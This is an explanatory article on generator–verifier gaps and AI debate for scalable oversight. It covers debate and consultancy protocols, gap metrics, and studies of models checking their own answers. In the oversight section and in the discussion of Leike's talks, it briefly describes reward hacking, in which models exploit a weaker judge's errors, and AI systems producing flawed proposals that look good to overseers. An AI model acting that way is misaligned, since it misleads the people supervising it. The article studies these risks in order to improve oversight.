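# Which generator-verifier gap does AI debate need? Self-checking, weaker judges and usable critique

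## What is being compared when people say that judging is easier than answering?

A generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a system produces answers and how well that system, or another one, tells right answers from wrong ones. The idea matters in AI safety because people will have to supervise AI systems on work they could not do themselves. If checking an answer takes less skill than producing it, a person or a weaker model can keep supervising a stronger one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) relies on a related hope. It proposes a scheme in which two AI systems argue over a question and a judge less capable than either decides who wins.

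Supporters of AI debate sometimes cite tests in which language models judge answers better than they write them. These tests don't all measure the same thing, because "judging" can mean several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. A short program with a real bug illustrates the differences.

### A bug in one line

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. The program uses two numbers, low and high, to mark the ends of the range it still has to search, and computes the middle as `(low + high) / 2`. In the textbook *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a program with this step correct and then tested it, but *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported a bug in it that had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bloch, a software engineer at Google, had written the same bug into Java's standard library,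 where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

The program fails on very large lists because a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a sum above this limit wraps round to a negative number. In a list of 1.5 billion entries whose target is in the upper half, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999 after one step. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is stored as −2,044,967,297. Half of that is still negative, so it is not a valid position in the list, and the program crashes.

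This line of code involves four different jobs. The *generator*, the model or person that produces an answer, writes the program (some papers say "solver" or "proposer"). Writing a correct binary search is harder than it looks. Bloch recalls that Bentley asked a class of incoming doctoral students to write one, and most of their programs were broken.

A *verifier* labels an answer right or wrong, in this case by saying whether the program is buggy, and doesn't have to give a reason. Telling right answers from wrong ones in this way is called *discrimination*. A coin toss would give the correct label half the time, so a verifier's skill can only be measured over many programs.

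A *critic* has the job of finding the bug. It examines an answer and states its objections for someone else to consider. An *actionable critique* is one that another party can check and then use to reject or repair the program. For example, the critic might say, "The sum in the midpoint line overflows once the list passes about a billion entries." The objection "This may fail on large inputs" is also true of the program, but it is much less useful because the other party still has to do most of the search for the bug.

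The *judge*, the verifier whose verdict counts, only has to confirm a bug that someone has pointed out. In schemes for supervising AI, the judge is usually weaker than the models it judges. Here the judge needs only to add two numbers and compare the result with a limit, so a reader who has never programmed can take a minute to confirm a bug that generations of programmers missed.

Although a confirmed bug proves that a program is wrong, the absence of objections is little evidence that it is right. Bentley's readers missed the bug in his program for twenty years. Bloch's fix was also flawed. A reader pointed out that the line he recommended for C and C++ was not guaranteed to work under the 1999 C standard, and Bloch corrected the page in 2008.

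Software teams already assign these jobs to AI in different combinations. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, which makes one system both generator and verifier. And 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which makes the tool a critic and the person a judge. A company can do both, and evidence that its agents label their own code well would not show whether its engineers can tell a real warning from a false one.

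### Why supervision depends on the judge

Developers train language models partly on ratings. A person or another model scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or, when a model does the scoring, from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rater's mistakes go into the training too. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will produce models that merely sound truthful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a more active form of the problem, reward hacking, in which the model learns during training to exploit its judge's systematic errors. They add that this gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, which will be the case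 for anyone overseeing very capable systems.

Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well; Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. In a third kind of task, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to detect. One could train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers, but a claimed flaw may also be hard to assess and may have flaws of its own. Debate has systems challenge each other's claims until they reach something the judge can settle. Supervising systems on tasks of this third kind is called *scalable oversight*, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define as the problem of supervising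 AI systems more intelligent than humans.

### The rules of debate and of consultancy

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
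5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

The judge is given a simple instruction, such as to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing. The model trains by self-play, debating copies of itself, much as programs learn to play Go. This also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. After training, the system can give its answer and stop after step 2.

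The binary search example can be written as a short debate. Alice submits the program and says it is correct. Bob objects that the midpoint sum overflows on a list of 1.5 billion entries. Alice replies that nobody has a list that long, which was a fair answer in the 1980s, and Bob replies that such lists are now common at large companies. The judge never reviews the whole program, because the debate follows a single line of objection and reply to a point the judge can decide. Irving and colleagues expect well-trained debaters to choose the line that determines whether the answer is correct.

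The proposal in "AI Safety via Debate" depends on its central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper adds that whether this is true "for any particular setting is empirical", so it offers the claim as something to test. Debaters do both the lying and the refuting, in front of a judge, so the claim does not directly compare a model's answering with its checking. The paper separately assumes that judging debates is easier than debating when it suggests training a model to stand in for the human judge.

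Experimenters have since varied the rules. Many assign one debater a right answer and the other a wrong one, so one of them always has to argue for the wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested an "open" debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen anyway and its opponent takes the other side. In the proposer–critic debate of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the proposer writes its own solution and the critic is free to agree with it. In the training game in the 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues, which is also close to the bug example, a generator solves a mathematics problem, a weaker model judges the solution, and a critic earns reward when the judge rejects it.

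To find out what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*, a version of the game without one. The judge again sees two possible answers but hears from only one expert, the consultant, who is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount of argument in each round. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of human feedback, in which an expert tries to mislead a rater who knows less.

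Kenton and colleagues (2024) warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the coin toss forces the consultant to argue for a falsehood half the time. In *open consultancy* the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers, which is fairer and closer to ordinary use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

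Experimenters also compare debate with a judge who gets no help, using two baselines that are easy to confuse. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the unaided judge answers the question by choosing between two options. Elasky and colleagues have a condition in which the judge sees a proposed solution with no further argument and labels it correct or incorrect. If the task is a programming problem, the judge's verdicts after hearing a critic should be compared only with its unaided verdicts on finished programs, because both test it as a verifier. Asking it to solve the problem tests it as a generator.

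### How "evaluation is easier than generation" changes its meaning

The best-known short form of the idea comes from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI. In the February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) began with the worry that AI systems will take on harder and harder tasks while the range of tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike's example was a language model that writes an entire codebase. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, Leike said, checking whether it is one is much easier than finding it would have been. From this Leike drew the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, adding that spectators can see who is winning at sport and buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

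The codebase example does not support the principle in that form. The smartphone example compares rating a finished product with making it, but the codebase example compares confirming a bug with finding one and leaves out writing the code. Someone who evaluates a codebase without help has to find its bugs as well as confirm them, and the ease of confirming doesn't show whether the two together take less skill than writing the code. In Leike's example, the second model does the hard part, which is finding the bug. Later in the talk, Leike adds the missing condition, which is that evaluating such a codebase stays easier than generating it if the evaluator works with an assistant that finds all the bugs.

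*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike's essay of December 2022, discusses a case where judging may not be easier. Leike asked whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it, a restriction that might be prudent with code from an untrusted AI. He conceded that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. For research, the essay uses peer review as evidence. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours and reviewing it about twelve, yet two committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. That figure measures only agreement on the verdict, since two committees can reject the same paper for different reasons, or accept it and miss the same error.

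By July 2024 Leike was making a narrower comparison. Describing experiments with a model trained to criticise code, Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, said that a bug might be really hard to find but should be much easier to verify once the critic has pointed it out. This claim is more modest than the slogan and fits debate better, because in debate the opponent looks for the flaw. The opponent still has to find it, which may be harder than in Bloch's case, where nobody hid the binary search overflow on purpose. As Leike acknowledged in the 2023 talk, an AI system optimising for approval has an incentive to produce proposals that look good to people but contain flaws they would struggle to discover.

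### Four things to measure

Keeping these jobs apart gives four quantities to measure. The first is the *self-gap*, how much better a model is at checking its own answers than at producing them. The second is the *cross-capability gap*, which is measured from a model's verdicts on another model's answers. For oversight, the case that matters is a weaker model checking a stronger one. Both gaps can be measured from verdicts alone, without reasons. The other two quantities are how well a critic can state real flaws and how well a weaker judge can recognise them as real. Measuring recognition must include testing whether the judge rejects invented flaws, since a judge who believes every objection would reject any correct program that a critic objected to.

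Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. A model may correctly label a program buggy without being able to identify the faulty line, and a critic may identify the line in terms the judge cannot follow. Elasky and colleagues separate two further comparisons for a similar reason. One is the critic's own gap between solving and checking. The other is its margin over the judge, meaning how much better the critic classifies answers than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. A critic can have a large gap between solving and checking and still classify answers no better than the judge.

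| Quantity | Who wrote the answer | What counts as success | In the binary-search example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers judged by verdict | The verifier itself | The label, right or wrong, is correct | A model labels its own search program buggy |
| A stronger model's answers judged by verdict | A generator stronger than the verifier | The label is correct | A weaker model labels the stronger model's program buggy |
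| Flaws stated | Any generator | The critic names a real flaw in a form that others can check | The critic points to the midpoint sum and gives a list length that breaks it |
| Stated flaws recognised by a weaker judge | A generator stronger than the judge | The judge accepts real flaws and rejects invented ones | The judge does the addition, confirms the overflow, and dismisses a false complaint about another line |

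## How is a gap calculated, and why can two papers disagree about its sign?

Every measure of a generator–verifier gap starts with a set of answers, whether each one is correct, and the verifier's verdict on each. Researchers then subtract one number from another, but they disagree about which numbers to use, so the same verdicts can give a positive gap, a negative gap or a gap of zero. Some researchers also use "gap" to mean a shortfall, in which case a large gap means a weak verifier.

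### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 16 of 40, or 40%. *Verification accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The verifier correctly accepted 54 right answers and correctly rejected 24 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 78 of 100, or 78%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, 54 of 70, or 77%.

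*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the labels "right" and "wrong". The F1 score for "right" is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the number of acceptances plus the number of right answers, which here is 108/130, or 0.83. The same calculation for "wrong", using rejections and wrong answers, gives 48/70, or 0.69, so macro-F1 is 0.76. Elasky and colleagues score their judges this way because plain accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict.

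The most direct measure of a gap is verification accuracy minus answering accuracy, which here is 78 − 60 = +18 points. Elasky and colleagues use the term "generator–verifier gap" in this sense. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) use a version of this measure for factual questions in *The Future of Facts*. They point out that researchers apply the same term to several distinct phenomena, from recalling a capital city to judging prose.

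*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines *verifier gain* as precision minus answering accuracy, which here is 77 − 60 = +17 points. Drawing answers from the model until the verifier accepts one is called *rejection sampling*. The gain estimates how much more often the accepted answer will be right than a first attempt would have been.

The two results are close only by coincidence. Write p for the share of answers that are right, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. Then:

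`accuracy difference = (1 − p)(1 − F) − p(1 − T)`

`verifier gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)`

The first line is the wrong answers caught minus the right answers refused, as a share of all answers (24 − 6 = 18 in the example). The sign of the second line depends only on whether the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones (T > F).

### The GV-Gap and its relative version

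Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, work question by question. They draw many answers to each question, weight each answer by the verifier's score for it, and ask how much the weighting raises the average quality. With right-or-wrong answers and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this means comparing the share of right answers among those accepted with the share among all of them. If p(x) is the share of right answers to question x before the weighting and q(x) the share afterwards, then:

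`GV-Gap = average over questions of [q(x) − p(x)]`

`relative GV-Gap = average over questions of [(q(x) − p(x)) / (1 − p(x))]`

If the hundred answers in the table were all attempts at one question, the GV-Gap would be +17 points, the same as the verifier gain.

Song and colleagues added the relative version because a model that is already 99% accurate can improve by one point at most, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Dividing each change by the room left for improvement accounts for this, but it also gives great weight to small losses on questions the model nearly always gets right. For example, if filtering raises the share of right answers from 50% to 60% on one question and lowers it from 95% to 90% on another, the GV-Gap is the average of +10 and −5 points, or +2.5 points. The relative gap is the average of +20% (a gain of 10 points with 50 available) and −100% (a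 loss of 5 points with 5 available), or −40%.

The two versions of the gap can have opposite signs for real models too. Song and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model score its own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 1 to 10, and kept those scoring at least 9. The GV-Gap was +0.70 and the relative gap was −0.35. The two versions can also rank models differently. When the model gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score, the 7-billion-parameter model has a larger GV-Gap than the 72-billion-parameter one (4.07 against 3.55) but a smaller relative gap (14.06 against 21.82).

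Even with the same formula, the cut-off for accepting answers can change the gap's sign. In another of their tests, the model assigns each answer a probability of being correct. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, accepting every answer with a probability of at least 0.7 gave a gap of +2.36 points. With the same model, questions and scoring method, setting the cut-off separately for each question, at the 70th percentile of that question's scores, gave a gap of −2.04 points. A report of a positive gap is therefore incomplete without the rule used to decide which scores count as acceptances.

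### A gap that a good verifier closes

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same name for a quantity that moves in the opposite direction. A model produces K answers to each question, and a verifier picks one. *Pass@K* is the share of questions for which at least one of the K answers is right, and the *success rate* is the share for which the verifier's pick is right. The paper defines the generation–verification gap as Pass@K minus the success rate. This is the share of questions for which the model produced a right answer but the verifier picked a wrong one, so a perfect verifier would bring the gap to zero.

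Suppose the first answer is right on 60 questions out of 100, at least one of ten answers is right on 90, and the verifier picks a right answer on 77. The improvement over the first answer is 17 points, and the shortfall from perfect selection is 13. A better verifier that picks a right answer on 85 questions has an improvement of 25 and a shortfall of 5. For this set of answers, the two measures always add up to 30, the difference between the first answer and perfect selection, so one falls by as much as the other rises.

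Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers by estimating how reliable each one is. With 70-billion-parameter models, it improved on the first answer by 14.5%. They describe this as shrinking the gap, but the same improvement would count as a larger gap as Song and colleagues use the term. Neither usage is a mistake, but a reader who compares "gap" figures across the two papers will rank the verifiers in the wrong order.

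### Why accuracy differences mislead

Now suppose only 20 of the 100 answers are right, and a verifier accepts one answer in ten at random. It accepts 2 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and it rejects 72 wrong ones, so 74 of its verdicts are correct. Verification accuracy minus answering accuracy is 74 − 20 = +54 points, three times the figure for the competent verifier in the first example. Its precision is 2 out of 10, or 20%, the same as the model's accuracy, so the verifier gain is zero. Rejecting every answer would raise verification accuracy to 80% and the difference to +60 points.

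Most of the answers are wrong, so a verifier can get a high accuracy by marking answers wrong most of the time. The answering model can't gain much from guessing, because a guess at an open question is rarely right. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore compares two scores with different baselines for guessing.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers are right and a verifier accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It judges 80 answers correctly, so the accuracy difference is 80 − 90 = −10 points. But of the 74 answers it accepts, 72 are right, so precision is 97%, a gain of +7 points over the original 90%. From the same verdicts, one paper could correctly calculate a negative gap and report that verifying is harder than solving, while another could correctly calculate a positive one and report that verification helps.

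*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, program synthesis and multi-step problems. Elasky and colleagues found the opposite on every model pairing they tested. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems gave the correct verdict 76–91% of the time. The result in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* is compatible with a positive verifier gain for the same models.

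Whether the sign of the accuracy difference guarantees the sign of the gain depends on how many answers are right. When more than half are right, a positive difference guarantees a positive gain. The verifier rejects more wrong answers than right ones, and because there are fewer wrong answers, it must reject them at a higher rate. If the difference is negative, the gain could still have either sign. When fewer than half are right, a negative difference guarantees a negative gain, but a positive difference doesn't determine the gain's sign. The positive differences in Elasky and colleagues' data guarantee positive gains because more than half the answers are right, but a positive difference on a benchmark where the model fails most questions would not.

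Researchers have several ways of correcting for the share of right answers, known as the base rate. Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of a verifier that always gives the more common label. If one in ten of a user's proposed answers is false, a verifier must be more than 90% accurate to score above zero. This correction rightly gives the random verifier above a negative score, since its 74% accuracy is below the 80% baseline. But it is too strict for the strong model's verifier, which also scores below zero, with 80% accuracy against a 90% baseline, even though filtering by its verdicts helps.

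*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Any verifier whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 50%, whatever the base rate. The three verifiers so far score 75%, 50% and 80%, and a verifier that scores above 50% always has a positive verifier gain. Macro-F1 also gives the random verifier a score near one half, 0.49, but it changes with the base rate. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.80 when half the answers are right and 0.66 when nine in ten are. Elasky and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing a judge's scores only within one pairing of models, on questions the judge completed in every format.

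A verifier's score depends on which wrong answers it is tested on, and no correction fixes this. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a question about France's capital, where "Banana" is a much easier wrong answer to reject than "London". A verifier tested on wrong answers the experimenter made up may do worse on the mistakes a model actually makes.

### Why pooling questions misleads

The calculation so far pools the verdicts from all questions. This is harmless if the questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that half are easy and half are hard, and that the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. Suppose also that a verifier can only tell easy questions from hard ones. It accepts 90% of the answers to easy questions and 10% of the answers to hard ones, regardless of their content.

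Out of 100 answers, one to each question, the verifier accepts 50, and 41 of those are right. Precision is 82% and the model's accuracy is 50%, so the verifier gain is +32 points. The true positive rate is 82% and the false positive rate is 18%, so balanced accuracy is also high, at 82%. But resampling answers to any one of these questions until the verifier accepts one does not improve accuracy. The accepted answer is right 90% of the time for an easy question and 10% of the time for a hard one, the same as without the verifier. The GV-Gap, which Song and colleagues average over questions, is therefore zero.

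Pooled precision weights each question by how many of its answers the verifier accepts, so easy questions dominate. But someone who resamples ends up with one answer per question, so every question counts equally. If a verifier accepted more answers on hard questions than on easy ones, pooling would understate the verifier's value.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two kinds of agreement with a standard identity. For a verdict V, the truth C and a question X:

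`Cov(V, C) = Cov(E[V|X], E[C|X]) + E[Cov(V, C | X)]`

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two things vary together, and E[V|X] is the average verdict on question X. The first term on the right measures whether the verifier accepts more answers on questions where the model does well. The second measures whether, on a given question, the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In the example, the total is 0.16, all from the first term.

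Landesberg measured the split on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate responses to each prompt. The judge, GPT-5, scored every response from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which is high enough that many developers would consider the judge usable. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Using the judge's scores to choose a response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores came from differences between prompts.

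Some of the weakness came from how Landesberg collected the scores, which missed distinctions the judge was able to make. The judge used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of responses, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised the recovered share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. Some of these choices were easier, since 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately unhelpful one. The reference scores were also quality ratings, which are less definite than a proof that an answer is right.

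The same problem probably arises with right-or-wrong verdicts. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The models accepted right answers more readily on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Acceptances are therefore concentrated on problems that the model was already likely to answer correctly.

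Zhou and colleagues avoid most of the effect in two ways. To measure error rates, they give the verifier four right and four wrong answers to each problem where enough exist, so the verifier can't use a problem's difficulty to predict whether an answer is right. To measure improvement, they have the verifier filter 64 answers per problem, calculate the share of accepted answers that are right, and average over problems. For problems where the verifier rejects all 64 answers, they use the generator's success rate without a verifier. Dropping these problems would inflate the score of a verifier that rejects every answer to difficult problems.

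Recognising hard questions is useful to a person who can decline to rely on an answer. In the example, 82% of the answers that person accepted would be correct. The skill does not help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Landesberg did not test its effect on training from human feedback but expects it to help little there, because the model learns from differences between rewards for the same prompt.

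### Does verifier gain predict what resampling delivers?

Lu and colleagues define the gain as a pooled figure, so it matters that they compared it with actual resampling. They paired each of twelve models, the three smallest from each of four families, as solver with every model as verifier, making 144 pairs. For each problem, the solver produced answers until the verifier accepted one, up to ten attempts. If the verifier rejected all ten, they kept the last. They then compared each pair's actual improvement, averaged over their datasets, with the gain calculated from a single round of verdicts.

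The calculated gains correlated with the gains from actual resampling, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three, as expected of a measure that describes unlimited resampling. If the calculated gains had come mostly from spotting easy questions, resampling would not have confirmed them, so the test is good evidence that verifier gain can rank pairs of models, at least small ones. It is weaker evidence about the size of any one gain, because the correlation would be just as high if pooling had doubled every calculated gain. Averaging over datasets can also hide a dataset on which the prediction failed.

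A limit on attempts matters most for a strict verifier. Suppose the earlier model, which gets 60% of its answers right, faces questions that are all equally hard and is paired with a verifier that accepts 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Precision is 94% and the gain is 34 points, twice that of the first verifier. But this verifier accepts only about one answer in sixteen. With ten attempts, it would accept nothing on roughly half the questions, and the real improvement would be about 15 points.

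Its accuracy difference is −14 points, which would be the more informative number for a debate judge. Someone filtering answers can discard correct ones and draw again, using more compute, but a judge has to rule on the answer it is given. This one would reject nine of every ten correct answers.

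## What does it show when a model checks its own answers well?

When a language model judges its own answer, it uses the same weights (the numbers set by its training) that produced the answer. It gets no answer key or outside opinion. Its judgments can still be informative, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next and because checking an answer is a different task from producing one.

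### How a model can improve on its own answers

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model asked the same question 100 times might give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Filtering depends on this variation. For a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, the GV-Gap on a question x can be written as:

`q(x) − p(x) = Cov(V, C | x) / E[V | x]`

This is the covariance between the verdict and the truth among answers to that question, divided by the share of answers the verifier accepts. If we treat the one hundred answers in the first example as attempts at one question, the result is 0.12 / 0.70, or +17 points, as before. If the model gave the same answer every time, the covariance would be zero and even a perfect verifier could not raise the accuracy.

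*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains why answering and checking differ by treating reasoning as a route through a network of intermediate conclusions. Answering a question requires the model to construct a valid route from the premises to the conclusion, whereas checking an answer only requires it to confirm that each step of a given route is valid.

Suppose an answer takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. All ten will be right in about 60% of its answers. Suppose the model then checks each step, and flags three in five wrong steps and one in a hundred right ones. It will accept 67% of the answers, and 81% of those will be right. So even a model that is fairly poor at checking single steps can be 21 points more accurate on the answers it accepts than on all its answers.

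This calculation assumes that the mistakes are slips, which the model has a fair chance of catching on a second look. If the model took a wrong step because it had learned something false, it will probably accept that step when it checks. If it misses every wrong step, accuracy stays at about 60%.

A model checking its own answers receives no outside information, so anything the check finds was already recoverable from the weights. The self-gap measures how much of that recoverable information a first attempt leaves unused. Part of the gap may come from extra computation, because it compares one pass with two.

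### What older models gained from checking themselves

Song and colleagues made the most systematic early measurements of self-checking. They used Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. Each model produced 128 answers to every question in two sets of mathematics problems and judged each answer once.

Almost no checking method helped the smallest models, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. This result probably depends partly on the cut-off for accepting answers. In a later test using the best-performing cut-offs, the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had gaps of 0.2 to 3.4 points, depending on the method.

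Among larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. This held only for some methods, such as having the model reason in writing before giving a score. The absolute gap did not rise in the same way. Larger models make fewer errors, so they can remove a growing share of their errors without gaining more points.

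The checking methods also caught different errors. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from each of three methods used alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. A self-gap therefore depends on both the model and how it is asked to check.

The gap almost disappeared on factual questions. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of questions with short factual answers. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. Every other gap was below one point. They suggest that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking its answer adds little. Even on small Sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check in principle, only the largest models improved.

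A model can also train on the answers it accepted and then repeat the process. When Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the apparent improvement in the first round came from the two smallest models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from checking.

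The answers also became less varied. After training, the models were more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare right answers, so training removed them. On those questions, the models may have settled on a wrong answer, leaving the filter no right answer to choose.

### Why newer models gain less

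These results suggest that self-checking should become more useful as models improve. But in Lu and colleagues' study of 37 models on nine benchmarks, better solvers gained no more from self-checking than worse ones, and models gained less from checking their own answers than from checking other models' answers. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families still showed some gain. The earlier results also came from older models, which reduces the conflict.

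Lu and colleagues propose that the stronger models already check their work while they answer. These are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before giving a final answer. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families.

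The first example of one hundred answers shows how this could remove a self-gap. The model gets 60% of its answers right, and filtering by its own verdicts raises this to 77%. Suppose that, after further training, the model runs the same check while answering and starts again whenever an answer fails. Its finished answers are now 77% right. Because they have all passed the check already, an identical second check would accept every one, and the verifier gain falls from 17 points to zero even though the model judges answers as well as before.

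The false positive rate also changes. The model used to accept 40% of its own wrong answers and now accepts all of them, because the only wrong answers left are ones its check misses. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers. They interpret this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the model's own reasoning, but the same pattern would appear without that bias.

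They also found evidence for the bias when they paired different models. A verifier accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled its own. However, similar models may also have learned the same falsehoods, which would mislead the verifier whatever the style of the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that models that answered better on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming also tended to prefer their own answers more when judging. Some of that preference is deserved, since a more accurate model's answer is more often right.

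A comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training fits the idea that they check while answering. In the Qwen3 family, training raised answering accuracy by 35.4% on average but lowered the gain from self-checking. The same training made these models much more useful for checking other families' answers, so the smaller gain probably did not come from a general loss of judging ability.

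The phrase counts are weaker evidence. The word "wait" in a solution does not show that the model caught an error, and the four families differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to prevent a model from checking while it answers and measure whether the self-gap returns.

### When answering is more accurate than checking

A model may use more of the relevant information when it answers than when it judges. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) tested two models on questions about a passage, which they could consult both when answering and when judging their own answers. Access to the passage removes most of the effect of each model's prior knowledge. On three of four benchmarks, the models were more accurate at answering than at judging their answers. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several pieces of information.

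That exception fits the ten-step example, since questions with more steps leave more room for mistakes. The base rate may also explain it, since questions with several steps are likely to produce more wrong answers, which favours a judge that rejects most answers. The other three results are still compatible with a positive verifier gain.

Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, which is how heavily a language model weights each part of its input. While judging, the models gave the passage between a fifth and a third of the attention they gave it while answering, and they gave very little to the proposed answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this pattern would be strange if the models were checking carefully. Further training on answering made the models accept too many answers when judging, and further training on judging made their own answers worse.

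*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also reports over-acceptance. The models tested accepted right solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. Giving them explicit criteria improved their verdicts, so some of the shortfall came from how the researchers asked for the verdict. A self-gap measured with one vague instruction may therefore understate what the model can do.

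*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested whether models overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right. The experimenters wrote mathematics solutions that reached the right answer through an obvious flaw, such as a circular argument or a missing premise. Reasoning models were up to 49% less accurate at grading these solutions than at solving the problems, while people graded them reliably. When the experimenters replaced a model's internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one, the model became more likely to reject the flawed reasoning.

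The models did not write these solutions themselves, so the result does not measure a self-gap. But it suggests that a model could score well on self-checking without examining the argument, by approving any solution that reaches the answer it expects. Most self-gap experiments grade only the final answer, so they would not detect this.

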